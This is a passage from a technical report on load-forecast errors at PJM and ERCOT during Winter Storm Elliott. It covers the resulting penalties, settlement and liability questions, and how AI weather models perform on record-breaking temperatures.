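| 17:45 the day before | 125,821 MW (7.62% low) | 120,177 MW (8.29% low) |
| 23:45 the day before | 125,821 MW (7.62% low) | 126,155 MW (3.73% low) |
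| 05:45 the same day | 125,475 MW (7.87% low) | 129,244 MW (1.37% low) |
| 17:45 the same day | 130,409 MW (4.25% low) | – |
| Actual load | 136,199 MW | 131,041 MW |

At 17:45 on December 23, PJM had already been in an emergency for fifteen minutes, yet its forecast for the next morning was still more than 8% low. PJM made most of the correction over the following six hours, which was probably too late to start the slowest plants.

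The actual loads in the table include 1,500 MW and 2,500 MW added back for cuts that contracted customers made at PJM's request. This is reasonable because the forecast estimates load before any emergency cuts. Without the adjustment, the 8.62% error would be 6.8%. PJM compares each day's highest forecast with that day's highest load, which gives errors of 6.6% and 7.2%.

Errors of nearly this size also occur in ordinary months. In June 2026, PJM's worst under-forecast of a daily peak was 6.00%. The errors in December 2022 did more harm because they came on consecutive days when plants were failing.

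### Why the models missed

PJM blames the missed forecast on extreme weather combined with a holiday. Temperatures fell by 29°F in twelve hours on December 23, the sharpest drop in a decade, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. Christmas Eve fell on a Saturday for the first time since 2016. Cold raises load and holidays usually lower it, and the models had very few past days with both to learn from. In Texas, ERCOT also under-forecast its load during the storm.

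This was distribution shift, but PJM's choice of training data made it worse. The models were trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, and PJM acknowledges that this period contained no cold as severe as Elliott's. The loads were less unusual than the weather, and the peak on the 23rd roughly matched PJM's median forecast for the highest load of that winter. Sotkiewicz lists PJM's ten highest winter peaks before the storm, all of them slightly higher than the peak on the 23rd. PJM therefore had records of comparable peaks, but the most recent of the ten was on 31 January 2019, a few months before the training period began.

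A longer training period also has a drawback, because old data may not reflect today's rooftop solar panels and heating. PJM could have kept the three-year period for training and used the older cold days as a stress test. Dispatchers would then at least have seen how far the models might miss in severe cold.

Sotkiewicz argues that the forecasters should have ignored the calendar and looked at the weather. He points to 30 January 2014, when temperatures were similar and demand peaked at 136,437 MW. That was an ordinary working Thursday, so it was an imperfect guide to the Friday before Christmas, but a far better one than the forecast PJM used. He also notes that gas prices for delivery on the 23rd had jumped about fivefold at one trading point, from $6.27 to $32.63, evidently because traders expected very high demand.

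PJM also checked whether customers had switched to electric heating, which would have caused a gradual shift, and found no sign of a significant change.

### The two emergencies

PJM appeared to have ample capacity planned for December 23. Its *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023) reports that PJM had called on over 155,750 MW, almost 29,000 MW more than the forecast peak. This margin depended on what generators had told PJM about their plants. The table shows what happened to load and plant outages.

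| Hour ending | Load | Plants out | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December, 05:00 | 88,237 MW | 13,449 MW | PJM is exporting about 7,500 MW |
| 13:00 | 115,048 MW | 24,032 MW | PJM has already called on its fast reserve, at 10:14 |
| 16:00 | 119,375 MW | 28,351 MW | Cuts to exports begin shortly afterwards |
| 18:00 | 130,856 MW | 33,040 MW | The first emergency begins at 17:30 |
| 22:00 | 133,096 MW | 36,054 MW | The first emergency ends an hour later |
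| 24 December, 03:00 | 121,487 MW | 40,243 MW | PJM cannot refill its pumped-storage reservoirs |
| 06:00 | 122,172 MW | 46,036 MW | The second emergency has begun, at 04:25 |

On the morning of the 23rd, PJM was still sending emergency power to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility to the south, and its exports to neighbouring systems reached almost 11,000 MW. From about 14:00, plants tripped or failed to start at a rate of about 1,800 MW an hour while load kept rising.

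At 16:17, PJM called on its synchronized reserve, which consists of running plants and other resources that can respond within ten minutes. The assigned resources delivered 51% of their required response. Just before 17:00, another large plant tripped, and PJM took 15 minutes and 52 seconds to recover from the loss. The reliability standard allows 15 minutes, with exceptions for some emergencies.

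By 17:30, supply was almost 3,000 MW short of what PJM needed to keep its system in balance. PJM ordered plants to run above their normal maximum and called on contracted customers to cut 4,336 MW. They cut only about 1,100 MW, partly because many were already using less than usual. The evening peak passed without disconnections, and PJM ended the emergency at 23:00.

Load normally falls overnight, which lets PJM pump water uphill and use it to generate power the next day. On this night, the lowest load was higher than the highest load on any 24 December in the previous decade, and there was no spare power for pumping. At 04:20, PJM called on all its contracted customers, expecting about 7,400 MW, and got about 2,400 MW. When it called on the synchronized reserve three minutes later, the assigned resources delivered 17%.

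At 07:30, PJM told transmission companies to be ready to disconnect customers. TVA and another neighbour, Duke, were already disconnecting theirs. Load peaked an hour later at about 130,000 MW. If PJM had lost another large plant or its imports from New York, it would next have considered lowering the voltage, which would have saved about 1,700 MW. The only remaining step after that was to disconnect customers. The second emergency lasted until 22:00.

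Even so, PJM beat its 99% target for keeping its imbalance within limits that month, as Smith and Kimmel show.

### How much of the strain came from the forecast

Plant failures strained the grid more than the forecast error did. PJM expected some failures, so only the unexpected outages count in that comparison. The outage rate peaked at 24%, or about 47,000 MW. The highest rate in the previous two winters was 7.9%, which would be about 15,500 MW for the same set of plants.

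On the evening of the 23rd, outages exceeded that level by about 17,500 MW and load exceeded its forecast by about 9,000 MW. The forecast therefore accounts for about a third of the unexpected gap. On the morning of the 24th, excess outages were about 30,500 MW. Set against the day's forecast error of 9,400 MW, the forecast's share is

$$\frac{9{,}400}{9{,}400 + 30{,}500} \approx 24\%.$$

These shares are rough, and they treat the two causes as separate. A low forecast can also cause outages, because gas plant operators who don't expect to run may not buy fuel. Sotkiewicz believes most of the fuel shortages were failures of coordination between gas and electricity. Gas supply problems accounted for just over 11,000 MW of outages at the worst hour. If earlier notice from PJM could have prevented all of them, about half of the gap on the 24th would be due to the forecast. That is an extreme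 assumption, since frozen wells and equipment had cut gas production in the region by about 30%.

The forecast error would have been harmless if the plants had been as available as their owners reported, because PJM's margin on the 23rd was about three times the error. But the owners of only 37 of 578 gas-fired plants had told PJM that their plants needed more notice than usual to start. In 92% of forced outages, PJM learned of the problem less than an hour before it happened, or afterwards. A perfect load forecast would not have corrected the owners' reports, though it might have led PJM to test them earlier by calling more plants.

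### How the penalties worked

PJM runs a capacity market, in which generators receive payments in advance for promising to be available. In an emergency, PJM compares each plant's output with its promise every five minutes. The charge for one plant in one interval is

$$\text{charge} = (\text{capacity sold} \times \text{balancing ratio} - \text{output} - \text{excused capacity}) \times \text{rate}.$$

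The balancing ratio is the share of all promised capacity that the system needs at that moment. It averaged 82.1% during Elliott, so a plant that had sold 100 MW had to deliver about 82 MW. The rate depends on the net cost of new entry (Net CONE), an estimate of what a new plant would need to earn from the capacity market, in dollars per megawatt per day:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{Net CONE} \times 365}{30 \times 12}$$

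The divisor is the number of five-minute intervals in 30 hours, so a plant that fell short by 1 MW through 30 hours of emergencies would pay a full year of Net CONE. The rate was $250.69 per megawatt per interval for much of the region.

Elliott lasted 277 intervals, or just over 23 hours. Suppose a plant had sold 100 MW and produced nothing throughout, with no excuse. Its charge would be

$$100 \times 0.821 \times \$250.69 \times 277 \approx \$5.7 \text{ million}.$$

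Sotkiewicz's figures imply that such a plant earned about $1.8 million from the capacity market that year, so it would lose more than three years of capacity revenue in two days. His own estimate of the charge, $69,442 per megawatt or $6.9 million for this plant, is about a fifth too high because he leaves out the balancing ratio.

PJM charged penalties totaling about $1.8 billion for about 750 plants and other resources, or 83% of what those resources earned from the capacity market for the year. The money funded bonuses for resources that had delivered more than their share, rather than going to PJM or directly to customers. Any reduction in the penalties would therefore reduce the bonuses. Nuclear plants earned more of the bonuses than any other kind of generator.

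The charges were large enough to threaten some companies. In its *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions Subject to Condition* (2023), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted PJM's request to let companies spread the charges over nine monthly bills, with interest. Companies chose that option for about 70% of the total.

Electricity buyers paid for their own low estimates through the ordinary energy market. They had bought about 124,300 MW a day ahead for the December 23 peak, at hourly prices of up to $224 per megawatt-hour. Load exceeded those purchases by about 10,400 MW, and the real-time price reached about $3,700. At that price, one hour of the shortfall cost $38 million, compared with $2.3 million at the day-ahead price. Buyers had been bidding low for years, partly because real-time power is sometimes cheaper.

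### The generators' complaints and PJM's defence

Between March and June 2023, generators and other market participants filed fifteen complaints. According to FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement* (2023), they mainly argued that PJM had made errors in its load forecast, had not followed the proper procedure before declaring the emergencies, and had penalised plants that it never scheduled.

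The complaint about unscheduled plants is the one most closely linked to the forecast. PJM's rules excuse a plant that PJM chose not to run, unless PJM needed the plant and left it off only because of a limit in the owner's offer, such as a long start-up time. If the forecast is too low, PJM can leave a slow-starting plant unscheduled the day before, find out too late that it needs the plant, and then charge the owner for not running it.

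The owner can argue that the plant would have run if PJM had asked in time, and PJM can answer that the owner sold capacity knowing how slowly the plant starts. Both arguments are reasonable, but under the rule the owner bears the risk.

Sotkiewicz criticises PJM for starting too few plants in advance. He lists the plants it started on the 23rd to provide more capacity, which total only about 1,600 MW by 16:31, and claims that it had committed none for that purpose the day before. PJM disputes this, reporting that it scheduled an extra 3,168 MW for the 23rd in its reliability commitment. Even if PJM is right, this extra capacity was small compared with the forecast error.

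PJM defends its plan as prudent given the information it had, and mostly blames plants that failed with little or no notice. It concedes that the forecast errors were "atypically large". It also answers the criticism that it kept exporting power while short of reserve. On the evening of 23 December, the emergency measures provided 3,472 MW. The lowest-priority exports were at most 1,683 MW in the two hours PJM examined, so cutting all of them instead would still have left it at least 1,789 MW short. PJM adds that cutting exports would probably have caused more of its neighbours' customers to lose power.

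This is a good answer on exports, but it leaves the argument about the forecast open. By that evening, it was too late for PJM to call on about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plants. If a better forecast had led PJM to start them the day before, and three-quarters had worked, they would have supplied about 2,300 MW, more than the 1,789 MW shortfall. On PJM's own figures, a better forecast combined with cuts to exports might have avoided the first emergency.

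The second emergency would have been much harder to avoid. The measures PJM took then provided 5,279 MW. Low-priority exports fell to 591 MW in the hour beginning at 08:00, so cutting them would have left 4,688 MW to replace, and the same slow plants would have covered only about half of that. About three-quarters of the penalties came from the second emergency, so even a generator that won the argument about the forecast would have had a weak case against most of its bill.

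### The settlement

PJM asked FERC in April 2023 to send the complaints to settlement talks. Constellation and Vistra, which were due large bonuses, opposed this. FERC sided with PJM, preferring a settlement to "years of ongoing litigation", and a judge led eight meetings over the summer.

The parties filed their agreement on 29 September, and FERC approved it on 19 December 2023. PJM's *Performance Assessment Interval Settlement Implementation* (2024) gives the terms: a uniform cut of 31.7% in the penalties, except for companies in bankruptcy, and a further $11.9 million off for certain parties. If the 31.7% cut had applied to every company, the total would have fallen to

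$$\$1{,}799.6\text{m} \times (1 - 0.317) - \$11.9\text{m} \approx \$1{,}217\text{m}.$$

This matches the $1.2 billion reported in Reuters' *FERC Approves $1.2 Billion PJM Settlement for Outages During 2022 Storm*. The plant in the example above would pay $3.9 million instead of $5.7 million, which is still more than two years of its capacity revenue.

The companies that had earned bonuses bore the cost of the reduction, and FERC noted that they would receive about 31.7% less. The agreement does not divide the 31.7% among the complaints, so there is no way to tell whether the complaints about the forecast contributed to the reduction. If they did, generators that had performed well paid for PJM's error. Constellation eventually supported the agreement and called it a "black box" settlement, according to Utility Dive.

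One group, the Chief Companies, objected that the deal cut their bonuses and shielded PJM from liability for alleged breaches of its tariff, the FERC-approved rules for its services. FERC refused to let them join the case because they had known about the complaints for months but moved to intervene only after the parties reached a deal.

The agreement released PJM from all claims over the storm, except for two issues left for FERC to decide. In its offer of settlement, PJM (2023) admitted no tariff violation or other wrongdoing. FERC said that its approval set no precedent on any of the issues. A generator that faces the same dispute after another storm will therefore have to argue from the beginning whether a bad load forecast is an excuse.

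### The limit on PJM's liability

PJM's tariff also protects it from most claims for damages. The tariff rules out liability for ordinary negligence, so a claimant has to prove intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence, which is roughly an extreme failure to take the care that a situation plainly requires. Even then, the claimant can recover only direct losses.

A claim over Elliott would probably have failed this test. PJM's staff warned of the cold four days ahead, raised the forecast for the 23rd and planned for a large margin. They may have been wrong to lower the forecast for Christmas Eve, but their reason for doing so had been sound on earlier holidays. A claimant would have a better case if PJM's records showed that staff knew a model failed in severe cold and used it without precautions.

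The limit did not prevent the generators from complaining to FERC, because they could seek relief from charges under the tariff without proving gross negligence. FERC was therefore a more promising place than a court to challenge the forecast, until the settlement ended that option too.

One practical argument for the limit is that a large award against PJM would largely fall on the companies that use its grid and markets, since PJM recovers its costs from them and has no outside shareholders to absorb a loss. The argument against it is that PJM bears little of the cost of its forecast errors. Its main incentives to improve are its reputation and pressure from its members and regulator.

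### What changed afterwards

The largest changes concerned power plants. Staff from FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies investigated the storm and published *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). The recommendations included completing new cold-weather standards and making gas infrastructure more reliable, according to Daily Energy Insider's *FERC, NERC release report on Winter Storm Elliott, recommend improvements*. PJM made thirty recommendations of its own and later announced better communication with generators and stricter accountability for how they report on and test their plants. The focus on plants is sensible because plant failures caused most of the strain.

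PJM also narrowed its definition of an emergency. During Elliott, calling on contracted customers was enough to trigger penalties. The new definition, which FERC accepted in July 2023, also requires a shortage of primary reserve, the reserve available within ten minutes. A forecast error that leads PJM to take early precautions is now less likely to expose generators to penalties.

PJM hired an independent party to look for ways to improve the forecast. It also planned to define conditions under which it would schedule more reserve ahead of time. That could help even if the models do not improve, because severe cold close to a holiday is easy to recognise in advance.

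PJM researchers Wu, Walter and Giacomoni then compared four new models with the forecast PJM was using, in *Hourly Electricity Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2024). They trained boosted trees, two kinds of neural network and a transformer on seven years of data and tested them month by month from April 2023 to May 2024. Boosted trees were slightly more accurate than the other new models and much faster. Boosted trees reduced the root mean squared error of PJM's forecast from 1,909 MW to 1,523 MW in one comparison and from 1,835 MW to 1,267 MW in another.

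Boosted trees were less accurate in the utility Dominion's Virginia zone, where new data centres keep pushing load above past levels. Wu and colleagues reduced the error there considerably by adding a second boosted-tree model to estimate the bias of the first.

These results are promising for ordinary days, but the test began more than three months after Elliott. A better test for severe cold would be to train the models only on data from before December 2022, then forecast load on the 23rd and 24th using the weather forecasts available at the time. The seven-year training period should help because it includes some of the winter peaks that the earlier models lacked. Boosted trees are still poor at predicting loads above any in their training data, so these models could also fail on a record cold day.

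In the storm of late January 2026, PJM made the opposite error and forecast too much load. It forecast about 147,000 MW, but the actual load stayed below 140,000 MW, so the forecast was at least 5% too high. For comparison, its average error for hourly peaks in November 2025 was 1.17%. Building closures may have lowered load during the storm, as the team had expected the holiday to do in 2022.

Two storms are too few to show whether PJM's staff now add too much load in severe cold. PJM could check by comparing the models' forecasts with the final ones for every very cold day since Elliott. If the final forecasts are consistently higher and less accurate than the models', the staff are overcorrecting. If the models' forecasts are also too high, the models need better data on how closures affect load.

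## ERCOT in December 2022: keeping an untested upgrade out of service

The storm behind PJM's emergencies also reached Texas, where ERCOT's load forecasts were too low four days in a row. Sixteen days before the storm, ERCOT had upgraded its main load-forecasting software, and the new version counted the effect of the Christmas holiday twice. ERCOT switched to a backup system, whose forecasts were also too low. ERCOT had enough spare capacity to avoid an emergency, but its forecasters had to choose between two poor forecasts just as winter demand reached a record.

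The vendor, Itron, says ERCOT declined to use software that it had not had time to test. But according to ERCOT, the upgrade was already running, and ERCOT stopped relying on it when the forecasts looked wrong.

### How far the forecasts missed

The table compares each day's peak load with the forecast made the day before. The figures come from ERCOT's public report on the storm (2023) and from S&P Global (2023).

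| Day | Forecast | Actual load | Under-forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 22 December | 67,775 MW | 73,658 MW | 5,883 MW (8.0%) |
| Friday 23 December | about 71,000 MW | 73,910 MW | about 3,000 MW (4%) |
| Saturday 24 December | 64,614 MW | 65,570 MW | 956 MW (1.5%) |
| Sunday 25 December | 58,262 MW | 60,870 MW | 2,608 MW (4.3%) |

An ERCOT spokesperson told S&P Global that ERCOT's day-ahead forecast is usually higher than the actual load, so four low forecasts in a row were unusual. The underlying error may have been larger. At the peak, Bitcoin mines and other large flexible customers cut their consumption from 1,530 MW to 130 MW, most of them because prices had risen. If the forecast did not allow for these cuts, it missed another 1,400 MW of demand.

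In *Review of Winter Storm Elliott*, Woodfin (2023) gave ERCOT's board three causes. The cold arrived faster and was more severe than the national weather models had forecast. The load models overestimated the holiday's effect. The load models' only data from such low temperatures came from days when ERCOT was disconnecting customers.

During the storm of February 2021, the highest recorded hourly load was 69,812 MW, but ERCOT estimates that it would have been 76,819 MW if customers had not been disconnected. A model trained on the recorded figures would underestimate demand in extreme cold by about 7,000 MW. Forecasters can train on the estimate instead, but the estimate is itself the output of a model.

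Weather probably explains most of ERCOT's largest forecast error, on December 22, although ERCOT mainly blames the software upgrade for the errors in its forecasts. That explanation does not fit the daily figures very well, because ERCOT names the 23rd and 24th, not the 22nd, as the days for which the upgraded software's forecasts were obviously too low. On the 22nd, the cold front reached the major cities several hours early, and load peaked after nine that evening. Two operators in the central United States that did not have ERCOT's software problem also made large errors. The peak forecast was off by 9% at the Southwest Power Pool and 5.5% too low at MISO.

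### What the operator and its vendors said

Itron's upgrade went live on 6 December. S&P Global reported that ERCOT forecaster Calvin Opheim, in a February 2023 presentation to an ERCOT working group, said the upgrade improved forecasts for extreme weather, allowed certain error corrections, and let ERCOT choose among all available raw weather models.

It also changed how the software adjusted for holidays. Suppose load would be 70,000 MW on an ordinary cold day and a holiday lowers it by 5%. The correct forecast is 66,500 MW, but if the software takes off 5% twice, the forecast is 63,175 MW, about 3,300 MW too low.

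Frank Monforte, Itron's director of forecasting solutions, said that this "was not an issue with the software". As he understood it, ERCOT had not had a chance to test the enhancements thoroughly and so chose other forecasts.

Both sides could be right. ERCOT builds its own forecasting models with Itron's software. If those models already included a holiday effect and the new version added another, the combination would have been wrong even if each part worked as intended. This is only a guess at the mechanism, but it suggests that an investigator should ask for Itron's notice of the change and ERCOT's test results. ERCOT should have checked its models against the new treatment of holidays if Itron clearly announced it; otherwise, much of the responsibility is Itron's.

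A back-test on data from Thanksgiving, twelve days before the launch on 6 December, would probably have exposed the fault. Running the two versions in parallel after the launch would not have been enough, because no major holiday fell between then and the storm. ERCOT later added holidays and other unusual conditions to its test procedures, which suggests that it had not tested them properly before. It could also have postponed the upgrade until spring, but it would have gone through the winter without the improvements for extreme weather.

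The backup came from General Electric (GE). Opheim said GE's models could use only one weather provider and had higher errors than Itron's would have had. GE replied that it was confident in its software and was helping ERCOT configure it properly. Like Itron, GE implied that the problem lay in how ERCOT had prepared the system.

Reliance on one weather provider removes the benefit of averaging, although that benefit can be small. If $n$ equally good temperature forecasts each have a typical error $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

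$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}.$$

Averaging three forecasts that each have a typical error of 4°F reduces the error to 2.3°F if their errors are independent, but only to 3.7°F if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Commercial providers often start from the national weather models, and Woodfin said those models missed the front's speed, which suggests that the providers' errors were highly correlated. More providers would have helped ERCOT, but perhaps not much.

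### When the fallback is also poor

ERCOT reports that the backup, though poor, did better than the version of the Itron models that double-counted the holiday, so it made the right choice between the two. Opheim's comparison is less favorable to ERCOT because he compared the backup with working Itron models, which he judged would have done better but which ERCOT did not have.

The harder case is an untested upgrade with no visible fault. Suppose that it would under-forecast by 2% if it works and by 10% if it does not, while the backup under-forecasts by 5%. If $p$ is the probability that the upgrade works, it has the lower expected error when

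$$2p + 10(1-p) < 5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.625.$$

Expected error is a poor guide here, though, because the harm starts only when the error exceeds the reserve. If the operator has enough reserve to cover a 6% under-forecast, the backup is safe and using the upgrade is an unnecessary risk. If the reserve covers only 4%, the backup is certain to leave the operator short, while the untested upgrade might not. The best response is usually to add reserve until the backup is safe.

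Woodfin told the board that the low forecast had not affected reliability because staff had deliberately prepared for more demand than the models showed. ERCOT's *CEO Update* (2023) reports that 80,817 MW of generation was available at the tightest time. Operating reserves never fell below 4,052 MW, and ERCOT declares an emergency at 2,300 MW. Plant owners deserve some of the credit because they had committed most of the capacity for the evening of December 23 themselves.

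Market participants still faced large gaps between day-ahead and real-time prices. On the morning of the 23rd, the real-time price reached $4,467 per megawatt-hour, far above the day-ahead price. The next day, the day-ahead price peaked at $2,539, while the real-time price never passed $155. The forecast was only one influence on these prices, but buyers had little protection if they bought in the more expensive market.

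ERCOT handled its wind and solar forecasts more systematically. Its meteorologists warned that the usual forecasts might be too high, so on 22 December it switched to more cautious ones, set at levels that actual output should exceed about 80% of the time. The cautious wind forecast turned out too low, but the usual one would have been slightly too high at the evening peak. The equivalent for load would be to plan for a high quantile of demand whenever the main model is out of service.

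### What a better fallback rule would need

The most obvious fallback was the version of Itron's software that ERCOT had been running until 6 December. It lacked the new features, but ERCOT had experience with it, and it presumably counted each holiday only once. ERCOT's report does not explain why ERCOT did not go back to it. A good rule would be to keep the old version ready, with current data, until the new one has run through a winter and its holidays.

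The operator should also test the backup on the same extreme days as the main model, so that it knows how bad the backup is before relying on it. Ideally, the backup would use different weather forecasts, because an error in a shared forecast can make both systems wrong.

The rule needs a trigger, such as a gap of more than 3% between the two forecasts for the same hour. Because a gap does not show which forecast is wrong, a named person should then compare both with loads on similar past days and choose one. That person should also record the reason, so that an investigator can tell a reasoned switch from a guess.

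Finally, operators should increase the margin when they switch to the backup model. If the main model's forecasts are 3% too low on its bad days and the backup's are 6% too low, an operator forecasting 71,000 MW needs about 2,100 MW more capacity than usual when using the backup. Mago, in *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT*, explains that ERCOT sizes two of its reserves from past errors in forecasts of net load, which is load minus wind and solar output. This is sensible on normal days, but if most of the past errors came from the main model, those reserves will be too small on a day when ERCOT is using the backup.

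ERCOT announced four corrective actions: a new external load forecast, models designed for extreme cold, more raw weather models, and better tests of upgrades. ERCOT (2023) reported in November that it had improved its software testing for holidays and was still working on the weather forecasts and cold-weather models. These measures should improve both forecasts, but none specifies when to switch or how much margin to add.

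### Who could have been sued

If an electricity retailer had relied on ERCOT's forecast for 23 December, bought too little power in advance, and paid more than $4,000 per megawatt-hour for the rest, it would have had almost no chance of recovering the money from ERCOT in court.

In June 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which means that a state cannot be sued in its own courts without its consent. One of the two cases it decided was about forecasts, though of a different kind. According to Chief Justice Hecht's opinion in *CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas*, investors called Panda built three power plants after ERCOT's 2011 and 2012 reports projected severe shortages over the following years. ERCOT then revised its projections to a surplus. Panda sued for fraud and negligent misrepresentation, seeking more than $2 billion, and the court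 dismissed the case.

All nine justices agreed that such complaints must first go to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which oversees ERCOT. They split five to four on immunity. The majority reasoned that ERCOT is an arm of the state because the commission has "complete authority" over its finances and operations. It added that ERCOT would have to raise its fees to pay damages, so electricity customers would bear the cost.

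The dissenters would have required evidence that the commission controlled the conduct in dispute. The commission required the reports that Panda relied on, but there is no sign that it told ERCOT which load model to use in December 2022. ERCOT might therefore have had to defend its choice of model in court under the dissenters' test. It does not have to under the majority's rule, because it is immune as an organisation, regardless of who made a particular decision.

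The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can't be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023) predicted that the ruling would free ERCOT from suits by thousands of Texans over deaths, injuries and damage. ERCOT's protection is broader than PJM's, whose tariff still allows claims for gross negligence. But ERCOT is immune only in its role as system operator, and claims under the Texas constitution can proceed. Neither limit would help the retailer, because forecasting is part of that role and a bad forecast is very unlikely to violate the constitution.

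The retailer could complain to the commission, which can fine ERCOT or remove it as system operator. Hecht suggests the commission could presumably also order ERCOT to recalculate payments. Persuading the commission to do so over a forecast would be harder, because the high price reflected a real shortage of cheap power.

The ruling does not cover Itron or GE, but their customers usually agree to limit a software vendor's liability. Common terms disclaim any promise that the software is accurate or fit for a purpose, exclude indirect losses, and cap the remaining liability, often at about a year's fees. If a faulty forecast cost an operator $5 million and the annual fee was $300,000, the operator would bear at least $4.7 million of the loss under such a cap.

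Itron's *Developer's Kit Technical Information License Agreement* is a public example of the first two terms. It covers technical information for developers, not forecasting software, so it is only a guide to how such clauses work. The licence provides the material "as is" and disclaims all warranties. It also excludes liability for consequential losses and for "cover", the cost of buying a substitute. In a forecasting contract, that exclusion could prevent an operator from charging the vendor for a replacement forecast like the one ERCOT decided to buy after the storm.

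A large buyer can negotiate better terms. Under Itron's *Software Addendum* (2025), the contract consists of the addendum, Itron's general terms of sale and the proposal for the particular customer. An operator could ask for the proposal to include an accuracy guarantee or a duty to announce changes to holiday settings. It would then have to make sure that the standard terms did not override that provision.

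ERCOT would have had a weak claim even under a generous contract. It noticed the fault and stopped using the software, so Itron could argue that any loss came from the backup and from ERCOT's own failure to test.

### ERCOT's forecasting tools in 2025

ERCOT's August 2025 paper on machine learning explains how ERCOT trains its forecasting tools for batteries and large flexible customers. The flexible customers matter more now than they did in 2022. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) puts crypto-mining load alone at 3,700 MW.

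Both tools retrain at the start of each day on the previous 240 hours of data and update their forecasts hourly. A ten-day window lets them adapt quickly as new batteries and mines connect, but it excludes the last holiday and the last cold spell. On 22 December, such a model would have trained on ten ordinary December days, with no example of how miners respond to a price above $4,000. Averaging seven models does not solve this, because all seven train on the same ten days. The extreme-weather neural network might help, if it trains on a longer history.

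In a typical week, the forecast for large flexible customers had a MAPE of 6.6%, or 185 MW. Between 16:00 and 19:00, the error rose to 16%, or 449 MW. The evening error matters more than the weekly average because supply can become tight as solar output falls.

Most of the safeguards in the paper concern data. The tools check their inputs for missing values and outliers, and avoid one kind of leakage by splitting the data in time order. ERCOT admits that much of its data is incomplete or inconsistent and that few of its staff are prepared to develop machine-learning applications. In 2025 it was setting up a framework for AI projects.

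The paper does not describe an acceptance test for new models or a rule for when to stop using one. ERCOT may have such rules elsewhere, but here they would need to be automated, because retraining produces a new model every morning and nobody can review each one by hand. A simple automated test would score the new model on a fixed set of past holidays, cold days and price spikes before it goes live, and keep yesterday's model if the new one does much worse.

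ERCOT also lists a possible future tool that would warn operators when the weather makes large errors in the net-load forecast more likely. It could help staff decide how much extra capacity to prepare, which they had to judge for themselves in 2022. But it would need examples of large errors in severe cold to learn from, and ERCOT has few of those.

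## AI weather models as an input to energy forecasts

Part of ERCOT's load forecast error in December 2022 came from weather forecasts, because the cold arrived faster than the national weather models had predicted. Those models simulate the physics of the atmosphere. Weather centres and technology companies now also offer forecasts from neural networks, and energy companies have begun to use them. The neural networks are usually more accurate on average, but researchers disagree about whether they are also better in record heat and cold, when a utility has most to lose.

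### Replacing the equations

A physics-based weather model starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that a weather centre builds from satellite, balloon and ground-station observations. A supercomputer then solves equations for the movement of air and heat, one short time step at a time.

An AI weather model usually starts from the same analysis but replaces the equations with a neural network. Most developers train the network on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In a typical design, the network takes the weather at one moment and predicts the weather six hours later. A ten-day forecast takes forty of these steps, with each prediction used as the input to the next.

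ECMWF began running its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operationally on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models and said that making a forecast took about 1,000 times less energy. ECMWF added an ensemble version in July 2025 (ECMWF, *Integrated Forecasting System*). An ensemble is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions, and their spread indicates how uncertain the weather is.

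### From weather to megawatts

The AIFS ensemble forecasts temperature near the ground, wind at 100 metres and the sunlight reaching the surface, which are the main inputs to load, wind and solar forecasts. ECMWF runs it on a grid of about 31 km in six-hour steps, out to 15 days. A forecaster who predicts hourly load has to interpolate between the steps, which makes the timing of a cold front less precise.

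A second model then turns the weather into power. *Two-Stage Photovoltaic Forecasting* (2026) keeps the two apart for solar plants, so an analyst can tell an error in the predicted sunlight from an error in the model of the plant. For wind, the conversion magnifies errors, because a turbine's output rises roughly with the cube of wind speed until it reaches full power. A wind speed 10% too low gives a power forecast 27% too low:

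$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271.$$

*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) measured how much weather inputs help day-ahead forecasts. They clearly improved solar and wind forecasts, but typically reduced the normalised average error of load forecasts by only 0.1–0.3%. That average is of little use for judging how much weather inputs help on a freezing morning, when a difference of a few degrees can affect whether a utility has enough power.

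Some users adapt the weather model itself. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned for the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec on observations from 2016 to 2023. It forecasts temperature, precipitation and wind at turbine height, as well as ice on wind farms and transmission lines.

Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, is taking a similar approach with Google. Google Cloud (2026) announced in September that the utility was deploying WeatherNext 2, an AI model that produces hundreds of scenarios in under a minute. Utility Dive reported that the utility had relied on traditional weather models, and that Google is helping it build a version that accounts for two lakes large enough to create their own microclimate. According to Google Cloud, Santee Cooper hopes to save up to $3 million a year on spot-market purchases.

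### A test on record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues make the most thorough case for caution in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026; preprint 2025). They took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica. They then identified every value in 2018 and 2020 that broke one of these records. There were about 249,000 cases in 2020, although one heatwave can produce many cases in neighbouring cells.

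The study tested three AI models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. It also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for operational use. It compared the models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The main test used lead times in multiples of 12 hours.

Across all 2020 weather, all three AI models beat HRES on wind, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most lead times. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The AI errors also had a consistent direction.

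| Record | Cases in 2020 | Usual AI error | Likely effect on an energy forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 162,751 | Too cool | Load too low |
| Cold | 32,991 | Too warm | Load too low |
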